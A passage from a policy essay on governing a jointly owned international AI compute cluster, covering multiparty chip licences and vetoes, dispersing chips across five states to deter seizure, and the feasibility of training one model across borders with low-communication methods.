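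States could also limit what future rules may contain. A ban on rules that disadvantage a particular country would reassure countries in the minority, but it is difficult to define "disadvantage" precisely enough for a chip to check. It would be easier to require that rules only become more permissive, since the designers could let users decline updates. After a serious accident, for example, states might forbid all large workloads and then allow safe types one by one. But nobody could force users to fix a security flaw or add a restriction later, even if more efficient algorithms made computations below the original limit dangerous.

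The effect of a deadlock depends on the rules already in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any proposed change, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so that ban would continue if the two countries disagreed. If the treaty instead allowed all training until the council prohibited it, the same voting rule would let either country block any restriction on training.

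### A minority with an off-switch

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' computing. They compare this to "mutual assured AI malfunction", which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. This veto would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to negotiate for a slowdown or a share of the technology, though states would not expect to use it regularly.

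A proposal that extends this form of deterrence would let about 30% of the member states trigger a shared off-switch, alongside an international organisation with its own powers of enforcement. The figure is only illustrative, and the threshold could be higher than 50%. If 30% can stop the chips, more than 70% must be willing to let them run. Because each state counts as a whole vote, the exact share depends on the size of the group:

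| Members | Enough to stop | Must be willing to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 (80%) |
| 10 | 3 | 8 (80%) |
| 20 | 6 | 15 (75%) |

Letting any two of the five states stop the cluster gives them the same power to block as requiring four to sign. The low threshold is meant to prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project by declining to intervene. But two states could also stop the cluster by mistake. If each state had a 10% chance of wrongly voting to stop in any week, and their mistakes were independent, they would wrongly stop the cluster about four times a year.

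A could block an off-switch that depended on a signal from outside, which is why the states would use licences that expire. They could turn the switch into a licence that needed four signatures, but the cluster would then stop if two states were merely unable to respond. Ansari notes that nobody has designed in detail a system that requires several independent jurisdictions to agree before disabling chips.

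### The veto objection

Sastry and colleagues point out that multiparty control stops a lone actor from imposing risks on everyone else, but can also concentrate power by giving each party with a veto enormous control over technical progress. They compare this to "vetocracy", a system in which so many groups can block decisions that the vetoes undermine even the goals they were meant to serve. For example, a state might block a training run meant to improve defences against cyberattacks.

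A state with a veto could also withhold its consent to get concessions on trade or territory that have nothing to do with AI, and the cost of delay would put pressure on the others to agree. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips in 2025 at about $500,000, so the five states' 1.2 million chips would cost about $37.5 billion. If the states spread that cost evenly over four years, an idle cluster would waste about $26 million a day. With equal shares, a state that refused to sign would lose about $5 million a day, and the other four would lose about $21 million between them.

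One reply is that some bargaining is desirable. Aarne and Petrie observe that a veto could help weaker states get a fairer share of the benefits, or persuade faster-moving states to take more safety precautions. They also consider the view that everyone with a major stake should have to consent to AI development because its consequences could threaten all of humanity. These arguments justify vetoes over decisions that impose new dangers on other states, but they don't justify letting one state interrupt a hospital's use of a model that everyone has already judged safe.

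The veto therefore need not cover the whole cluster. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying it to research chips while chips that serve existing models operate under the fallback rules. Sastry and colleagues intend multiparty control for the riskiest training runs and uses of models, and say that only extreme scenarios may justify it. Limiting the veto would make a refusal much less disruptive, although a country whose frontier programme depended on one foreign signature would still have reason to object. Requiring four signatures rather than five would prevent any one country from blocking use alone, but two could still do so together.

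### Silence, lost keys and emergencies

A state may fail to sign without meaning to refuse. Suppose each of five states is out of contact 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, permission would be unavailable for about 18 days a year in total. This falls to about nine hours if four must sign and about five minutes if three must sign. Licences that last several days would cover most short failures but would not help if a state lost its key permanently.

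The states also have to decide what silence means. If the system counts silence as refusal, anyone who disrupts a state's communications can veto a request. If it counts silence as consent, A can get B's consent by cutting B's cable. Lowering the threshold when fewer states respond is also dangerous. If the rule changed from three of five to two of three when D and E went silent, A and one ally could take control by keeping D and E offline. It would be safer to fix the number of signatures required and set it low enough that one state can be absent.

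If one state loses its key, a three-of-five rule becomes three of four in practice, so two refusals are enough to block. An all-must-sign rule blocks everything until the states replace the key, which may be impossible if the list of keys is fixed in the chips. But if three states can replace a key by declaring it lost, they can also expel a member that disagrees with them. Replacing a key against its holder's wishes should therefore need as many votes as expulsion. Each state should also keep its own backup under divided control at home.

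A change of government raises a similar problem. If two rival governments claim to represent B, whichever holds the key can sign. The other states could agree in advance not to count B's signature during such a dispute, but they could enforce this only by refusing to sign themselves. If four states must sign, any two of the other four could enforce it this way.

Short licences let a newly elected government change its predecessor's policy early, but an election can then interrupt a training run that takes months. Rules that need unanimous consent to change bind a new government more tightly, as long as other countries keep extending them. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, which would give its partners time to react.

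An operator can stop a cluster in an emergency without using the keys. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, it can disconnect the data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders can verify this by measuring the site's power use, and perhaps by thermal imaging. Disconnecting a whole site also stops any unrelated computing there, so operators may prefer to unplug only the AI servers and let inspectors confirm it with cameras. Both methods fail if the operator refuses to act, because the other states cannot reach its switches.

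Starting work in an emergency is harder because several governments may need to sign within hours. The states could sign limited emergency licences in advance, for example for defence against a large cyberattack. Each licence would have to name the approved model as well as limit the computing, because even a small share of the cluster could otherwise be used to train a new model. At full speed, 1% of the five states' cluster, or 12,000 H100s, can perform about 10²⁴ operations in a day, which is as much as Scher and colleagues would allow for an entire training run.

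### Who gets a key

Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China because no agreement could work without them, and because fewer parties can change the rules more quickly. The council they propose could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI. Aarne and Petrie would also make major states or blocs the approvers, but they suggest that smaller countries could act together as a single approver. This would give those countries a reason to join, although they would need a voting rule among themselves.

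Key-holders do not have to be national governments. For control within one country, Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and say the holders should have incentives to judge risks accurately. An auditor paid by the developer would have a reason to approve too much, while a competitor would have a reason to refuse. Two separate organisations are also not independent if the host country's law lets its government order both to sign.

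Adding key-holders improves decisions only if they judge for themselves and the threshold is suitable. With the same 10% error rates, moving from three of five to five of nine would cut the chance of each kind of mistake from 0.86% to 0.09%. But if everyone had to sign, going from five key-holders to ten would raise the chance of blocking a good run from 41% to 65%. Adding four keys held by A's close allies would be worse than adding none, because A would then have the five signatures it needed.

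## Placing the chips in several countries: what a government gains by seizing its part

Signatures restrain a host state only while the locks on its chips hold. If the chips are dispersed among several countries, so that no one territory holds enough of them to be decisive, the state gains less by breaking those locks.

### The 1946 plan for atomic plants

American officials proposed dispersal for atomic energy in 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on international control, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drew up the plan. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) recommended an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries and companies would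 keep the less dangerous work, such as research with small reactors.

International ownership could not stop a country from seizing the atomic plants on its territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. It also conceded that while all the plants were in the United States, other nations had to trust American intentions or build secret plants of their own. The report therefore called for the Authority's charter to include a plan for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs.

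The board also estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war, and the seizure itself would warn everyone else. The board relied on this delay and, to keep it long, recommended small stockpiles, plants of the least dangerous design, and "denatured" material, which is unsuitable for bombs without further processing.

The balance would have come about gradually. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that some of the plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. Other countries would have had the least protection during this period. A joint AI cluster would have the same weakness if the five states built it one site at a time, because the first host would hold all the chips until the second site opened. The states could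 avoid this by delivering chips to all five sites in equal batches.

The atomic plan never got that far. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, had added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused to give up the veto and wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side seemed willing to change its position over the next six months. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Department of Energy considers the plan to have been dead by early 1947, and in September 1949 President Truman announced that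 the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion.

The governments disagreed about vetoes and the order of steps, so nobody ever tested whether dispersal would deter a seizure. The idea also applies imperfectly to chips, because the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling quickly, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. A seized share of a cluster therefore becomes more useful with time.

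### What a fifth of the cluster is worth

If a training run takes T days on the whole cluster, a government with a share s of the chips needs T/s days for the same run. If T is 90 days, A needs 450 days with its fifth. Two states acting together need 225 days, and three need 150. These figures assume that the distance between the five sites doesn't slow training. If it does, A's site alone can train at more than a fifth of the whole cluster's speed.

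Better algorithms shorten the wait. Let g be the factor by which the computing needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, A's share can do what s × gᵗ of the cluster can do today. It matches the whole of today's cluster when s × gᵗ = 1, which gives

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

For a fifth of the chips and g = 3, this is 1.61/1.10, or about 1.5 years.

However, A can start sooner. It could begin at once with today's methods, or wait a few months for better ones and accept a run longer than 90 days. If it waits t years, it finishes after t + (T/s)/gᵗ years, with T also in years. The last column of the table gives the earliest finish A can achieve by choosing the best time to start.

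| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | One state's fifth matches today's whole after | Three states' share matches it after | One state's earliest finish for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 5.6 months | 433 days |
| 6 | 0.9 years | 3.4 months | 365 days |
| 16 | 0.6 years | 2.2 months | 293 days |

At g = 6, for example, A does best to wait about 160 days and then train for about 200. Across these values of g, dispersing the chips among five states delays A by seven to eleven months compared with the 90 days it would need with the whole cluster.

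The delay grows slowly as countries are added. Going from five equal shares to ten adds about eight months to the time A needs to match today's cluster if g is 3, and three months if g is 16. To make that time two years, the states would have to limit each host to 1/9 of the chips if g is 3, 1/36 if g is 6, and 1/256 if g is 16.

Unequal shares would protect much less. If the joint cluster were divided the way the world's AI compute is now, with 72% in the United States, the US government could seize its part and finish the 90-day run in 125 days.

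### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of g differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the newer estimates of AI progress that compute does not explain. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, it compares models of different sizes within three Llama families, each built with the same methods. On average, a model's score rose by 0.168 each time its training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the most capable models from all developers, the part of the score that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that improvement with compute alone,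 a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute.

The result depends heavily on which family of models is used for the first number. Llama 2 gives a g of about 4 and Llama 3.1 about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms rather than the highest scores, they got a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Dispersal would delay A's 90-day run by almost a year if g were 1, but by less than five months if g were 60. Basing a treaty on one value of g would be risky, so it would make sense for the states to plan for a high one.

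A state with few chips might benefit less than these figures suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, growth in computing drove much of the apparent progress in algorithms, and a government that could not add chips would miss part of it. This probably matters little for a fifth of a frontier cluster, which is still very large, but it would matter more if each host had a hundredth.

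### Rivals, other chips and the time to restart

The formula compares A's share with today's cluster, but A's former partners would keep advancing too. They would have four times as many chips as A, could use the same published methods, and could keep buying chips while denying them to A. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If the four partners kept up that pace and A bought nothing, they would have about 17 times A's computing power by the time A matched today's cluster at g = 6.

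A lead of that size would preserve the strategic balance that Lilienthal's board wanted, but it would not help against a danger that depends only on what A's model can do. A model good enough to help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when other countries have better ones. Barnett similarly argues that as efficiency improves, governments have to keep lowering limits on training and monitoring smaller clusters, and that the approach would fail altogether if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

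Chips outside the agreement shorten A's wait. If A also owns 240,000 H100-equivalents privately, it has two fifths of the joint cluster's compute after the seizure and matches today's joint cluster in six months rather than eleven, again at g = 6. If its private cluster is already as large as the joint one, seizing its site adds only a fifth to what it had, which would hardly justify the diplomatic damage.

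The time A needs to restart helps its partners, but less than it might seem. A would have to break the locks, replace foreign staff and manage without spare parts from abroad. But at g = 6 or 16, the best plan is to wait more than five months before training anyway, so locks that held for five months would barely set A back, provided its researchers could use the time to improve their methods. Locks would have to hold for much longer than that to add to the protection dispersal already gives.

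### If a finished model is on the site

All these delays apply to training a new model. If A's site holds a complete copy of a finished model that A can read, A can use it as soon as it has working chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that only a few are needed to run it. With a fifth of the chips, A could run about a fifth as many copies as the whole cluster could. If each copy needed eight chips, that would be 30,000 copies at once.

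A could gain from the seizure without unlocking the chips, by taking a finished model and running it on chips it already owned. The weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, so a model of that size could be carried out of the building on a portable drive. Lilienthal's board could count on a year or more between a seizure and a usable arsenal, but the partners of a state that took a finished model might have no time to respond.

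Dispersal can make this problem worse, because each additional site with a full copy of the model is another place where a government could take it. If five host governments each had an independent 2% chance of seizing their site in a given year, the chance that at least one would take the model that year would be nearly 10%. The states could reduce the risk by keeping finished models at fewer sites or by storing only part of the weights at each site.

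A stolen model could also speed up the training of its successor. If the model could do AI research, as Barnett warns, A could use it to improve its algorithms, raising A's own g while its partners were still deciding how to respond.

### Dispersal or a few monitored sites

Several proposals would bring chips together. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to locate existing AI chips, consolidate them and monitor their use. Barnett would have fewer chips sold directly to small buyers, who would instead be offered remote access to large data centres. He fears that once chips have spread widely, governments may never be able to find them all.

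The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* applied the same logic to atomic energy, arguing that it is easier to discover a banned activity than to tell whether a lawful one is serving a forbidden purpose. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a danger signal. Likewise, if large clusters were legal only at declared sites, inspectors who found one elsewhere would know it was illegal without having to work out what it was computing.

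The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because protection against seizure depends on the number of countries, while ease of monitoring depends mostly on the number of buildings. The table compares three ways to house the five states' 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Its figures are based on the power use per unit of computing of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and on a price of about $37.5 billion for 1.2 million H100s.

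| | One site in one country | One site in each of five countries | Ten sites in each of five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share one host can seize | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Sites to inspect | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| H100-equivalents per site | 1.2 million | 240,000 | 24,000 |
| Power per site | 1.3 gigawatts | 260 megawatts | 26 megawatts |
| Value of the chips on each site | $37.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $0.75 billion |

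Splitting a country's share of the chips among ten buildings gives no extra protection against that country's government, which can seize all ten. It also makes a seizure harder for partner countries to recognize. If a government took over its only site, that would be obvious within hours, but a government with ten sites could close one for "repairs" and see how its partners reacted.

Inspection is also easier with fewer sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whereas most other methods need years of research. Every additional site needs its own inspectors and cameras. Even small sites need inspection, because developers might link several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips for a large training run. The same paper notes that concentrating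 compute reduces the number of governments that must take part. Dispersing a cluster across five countries increases that number, since inspectors need access to all five and any of the five can expel them. In return, each host that admits inspectors can send its own to the four other sites.

Five sites would cost more than one because the states would need five sets of buildings, technicians, guards and spare parts, plus fast links between the sites if they wanted to train one model on all of them. Electricity is the main exception, since few places can supply 1.3 gigawatts to a single customer at short notice and five grids could more easily supply 260 megawatts each.

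### Drones over the Gulf

War is another reason not to put all the chips in one place. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AP attributes the drones to Iran, but Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) says it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the data centres.

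The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but AP notes that these are meant to keep out intruders, not stop missiles. AWS had also dispersed its computing, but only locally. It divides each region into at least three zones within 100 kilometres of one another, so that others can take over when one fails. This works well for a fire or a power cut, but the war damaged several zones in Bahrain, and the whole region was effectively offline six months later, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of its three zones in the Emirates.

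The strikes hit general cloud data centres, so they do not show how a frontier training cluster would fare, but they are evidence that buildings within 100 kilometres of one another can be hit in the same war. Five sites in five countries would be safer, unless the countries were neighbours or would all fight in the same conflict. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could keep working, and the five states could likewise back up a half-finished training run abroad. However, if a backup contained the complete weights, the country storing it could seize them.

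Dispersal would also make it harder for A to seize its own site and destroy the rest. If the whole cluster stood in one country, a rival could destroy it with a single attack. With five sites, A would have to attack four other countries to hold the only working part.

The sites' vulnerability to attack could also help with enforcement. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases governments might have to use military force to stop forbidden AI development. If A seized its site, its partners would know exactly where its 240,000 H100-equivalents were, and an air force could easily destroy a building that is vulnerable even to drones. The threat would be weaker if A had spread its chips among ten sites or put them underground. The five states might therefore agree to build large sites above ground and forbid their hosts to fortify them, although this would also leave the sites exposed to drone attacks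 by others. An attack would not destroy any copies of the weights that A had already made.

The agreement could also collapse without a seizure. If all the chips were in one country, that country would keep them and the other four would have none. If they were spread across all five, each government would keep a cluster that, at g = 6, could match today's combined cluster in less than eleven months. Lilienthal's board regarded such a balance as protection in case international control failed. But for those who mainly fear that someone will build a dangerous model, five independent programmes could be worse than one.

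## Training one model across borders

Five sites in five countries amount to one cluster only if they can train the same model together. This is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. During pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, the chips use each batch of text to calculate changes to the model's parameters, or weights. They combine these changes, known as gradients, and update the model before starting the next batch. In a conventional data centre, chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

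Normally all the chips wait for each exchange to finish, so one broken chip can stop the rest. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. A cluster spread across five countries would add long cables and five electricity grids to the things that can fail.

### Three ways to divide the work

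Developers divide training among chips in three main ways, and usually combine them. With data parallelism, each site has a copy of the whole model and processes a different part of each batch. The sites then average their gradients and make the same update, so the copies stay identical.

The other two methods divide the model itself, which consists of layers that process the text one after another. Pipeline parallelism gives each site several consecutive layers. A's chips would run the first fifth of the model and send their intermediate results to B, and so on to E. The corrections would then travel back from E to A.

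Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside every layer, so the chips must exchange results within each layer. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If a model has 100 layers and its chips exchange results at least once per layer in each direction, splitting them between two sites that far apart would add at least a second of waiting to every pass. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a single machine, whose internal links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second.

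| Method | What each site holds | What crosses the border | If A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The complete model | Gradients or weights, at each exchange | A and the others can each continue |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Intermediate results for every batch | Training stops until someone replaces A's layers |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Results from inside every layer | Training stops until someone replaces A's parts |

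Data parallelism suits long distances best, but it does not divide custody of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes this point about an earlier volunteer run, in which every participant computed gradients for the whole model and so had a copy of the weights. In the five-state cluster, A would have a complete copy from the first day of training and could leave halfway through to finish the model alone.

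*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a joint plan by GENCI, France's national computing agency, and the University of Bristol to let national computing centres contribute to shared training without giving up control of their data or machines. This would protect each country's data from its partners, but it would not stop a centre that trains the complete model from using that model on its own.

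### A trillion parameters over one cable

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. A complete set of weights or gradients is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, they spend most of their time waiting. Exchanging only after every 500 steps reduces the wait to about 3 percent of the total time.

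| | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing between exchanges | 10 seconds | 5,000 seconds |
| Time to send 2 terabytes | 160 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Added to computing time | 1,600% | 3.2% |
| Length of a 90-day run | 4.2 years | 93 days |

This calculation counts one transfer in one direction, but ring all-reduce, a common method of averaging, sends up to twice that volume over each site's link. With five sites, it sends 1.6 times the volume, which raises the overhead from 3.2% to 5.1%. The calculation also assumes that the link always runs at full speed and that the chips never compute while sending. Its most important assumption is that the model learns as much from 500 separate steps as from 500 coordinated ones. If more chips shortened each step to one second, the overhead would be 32%.

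The countries could instead buy a faster connection. To exchange 2 terabytes after every 10-second step and slow training by only 5%, they would need 32 terabits a second, about a sixth of the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, which would train a model of 72 trillion parameters over 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Crossing an ocean would cost more, and Epoch AI expects that permits would be complicated even between American states.

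Pipeline parallelism cannot reduce traffic by exchanging data less often, because every batch must pass through every country. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used batches of up to 63 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its V3 model. If a model represented each token by 16,000 two-byte numbers, training on a batch of that size would send about 2 terabytes over each border in each direction. This is as much as the gradients in the example, and it grows with batch size.

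Avraham and colleagues compress the intermediate results about a hundredfold, which would cut the transfer from 160 seconds to 1.6. They also point out that doubling a model's width doubles the data transferred but quadruples the computation, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The best-known method of training with few exchanges is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy for H steps. The sites then calculate their average change:

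Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the shared weights at the last exchange, θ_m is site m's current weights, and M is the number of sites. Suppose one weight was 1.00 and the five sites now have 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. The average change is a decrease of 0.06, and subtracting it would give 0.94. DiLoCo also uses earlier changes, so if those were also decreases, the new shared weight would be somewhat lower than 0.94. All five sites then continue training from the new shared weight.

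*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight workers trained this way did as well as fully synchronised ones while communicating 500 times less. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in pieces while the chips keep computing. In the trillion-parameter example, this would turn a burst of 2 terabytes every 5,000 seconds into a steady flow of about 3.2 gigabits a second.

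The evidence on how much learning DiLoCo loses is mixed. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that it sometimes beats ordinary data parallelism. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes from the same results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss grows steadily with the number of sites, five sites would need about 1.4 times as much compute as one. A 90-day run would then take 123 days, and A's own site, which avoids this loss when it trains alone, would equal 27% of the joint cluster's effective compute instead of 20%.

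Google DeepMind's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer makes sites wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central "syncer" that collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the combined result. Training can continue even if only one site responds. With eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also worked with mixed chip generations, which would help states that had bought different hardware.

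The same paper simulates a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year. Conventional training that can continue on fewer chips when some fail does useful work 58% of the time, compared with 82% when the chips are divided into four independent groups and 88% with eight. That gain might outweigh the learning lost by dividing the run among five sites. But a single country could get the same benefit by dividing one large data centre into independent groups.

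This resilience also means that none of the five states could stop the training by withdrawing. Whoever ran the syncer, however, could leave a state's contributions out of the shared model, so the states would need to agree on who ran it and let everyone check what it combined.

### Sites that belong to one company

Companies already train models across several sites. According to Epoch AI, Google split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both used data parallelism.

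Google DeepMind has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. The trained model is tiny by frontier standards, so the run is better evidence about the links than about the quality of a frontier model trained this way.

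Microsoft is working at a much larger scale. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* announces a dedicated network between its new AI data centres. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that the sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs at each. Microsoft's announcement describes what the sites are designed to do and doesn't report a completed training run.

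These sites are the closest existing precedent for the five-state cluster, which would also consist of a few large data centres with dedicated links. Distance alone therefore seems unlikely to prevent joint training. But Google's four regions and both of Microsoft's sites are in one country, and a single company controls each group of sites. Neither company needed five governments to approve the same software update or to let foreign engineers repair a fault.

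### Strangers on the internet

Other groups train models over ordinary internet connections, using chips that belong to many people. The largest such run with published results, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, they computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, though the two were trained on different data.

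Avraham and colleagues took the other approach in Pluralis-8B, dividing the model's layers into seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Each participant holds | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines at once | The complete model | 82.1% of time spent computing |
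| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in total | The complete model | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines in total | One of seven stages | 63% of the output of centralised H100s with equal computing power |

The first two figures in the last column account only for time lost to communication, while the third compares the amount of text processed with what a central cluster of equal computing power would process. The column therefore does not show that dividing the layers is less efficient. None of the three figures includes any loss in how much the model learns from the text.

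Pluralis-8B is more relevant to divided custody because Avraham and colleagues designed it so that no participant ever had all the weights. However, their company, Pluralis Research, hosted the services that saved backups of the run. In a five-state version, the states would need to divide the backups as they divide the layers, or whoever kept the backups could have the whole model.

Dividing the training of a model does not by itself divide custody of the model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs by assigning different "experts", specialised parts of the model, to different machines. But the machines regularly share their trained experts, so the parts do not stay separate.

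Covenant-72B also offers a way to deal with a state that tries to sabotage the joint model by sending false updates. Its validator checks a sample of the updates to see whether each improves the model's predictions, and rescales every participant's update so that an unusually large one cannot dominate. The five states could use similar checks, although these would probably miss an update that improved ordinary predictions while adding a hidden fault.

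Training runs over the internet still use far less compute than frontier runs. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, using a standard estimate of six times parameters times tokens. That is roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. It considers this unlikely within the decade because the organisers would have trouble gathering enough chips. It sees slow internet connections as a smaller obstacle, and *DiLoCoX* (2025) already proposes a low-communication method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters.

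### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and separate sites can do it almost independently. They receive new weights from time to time and send back text, which is far smaller than a set of gradients. Epoch AI notes that the sites can often use weights two to five updates old, so they can keep working while new ones arrive.

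The largest reinforcement learning run over the internet that Epoch AI found was INTELLECT-2, which improved a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating answers used four times as much computing as those updating the weights. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in future giant clusters to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so slow links between countries may become less of an obstacle. But each site that generates answers normally needs a complete copy of the model, which it can then keep.

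Inference needs even less communication, because if every site has the complete weights, each can serve its own users without contacting the others. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* recommends a similar arrangement, in which countries share the cost of training and then run the model independently. This would stop partners from cutting each other off, but would also let any of them use the model without the others' consent.

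Dividing the layers among the five countries would prevent that but slow the model down. A model writes one token at a time, and each token would have to pass through all five sites before the model could start the next. If the full circuit were 20,000 kilometres long, the signal alone would take 100 milliseconds, limiting each answer to ten tokens a second. A 50,000-token chain of reasoning would take at least 83 minutes. The cluster could work on many answers at once, so its total output need not fall nearly as much, but the delay would make it unsuitable for urgent work such as defence against a cyberattack.

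### The same methods outside the agreement

Better distributed training also helps anyone who wants to break the agreement. If A and B both seized their sites, they would gain much more by training one model together than by working separately. A government with undeclared chips at several sites could likewise use them together to train a model. Large clusters are easy to detect, but this helps regulators less as scattered chips become more useful, a problem that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) raises.

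The five states need low-communication training less than a violator does, because they can openly lay fast cables between declared sites. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that on land these cables would add little to the total cost. A government hiding a project has more reason to avoid conspicuous new infrastructure. Progress in low-communication training may therefore weaken enforcement more than it improves the joint cluster, unless the partners are too far apart for fast cables to be practical.

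The slow growth of volunteer projects offers limited reassurance, because a government can use the chips it already controls instead of recruiting volunteers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. A count of chips is useful regardless of where they are or how well they can work together.

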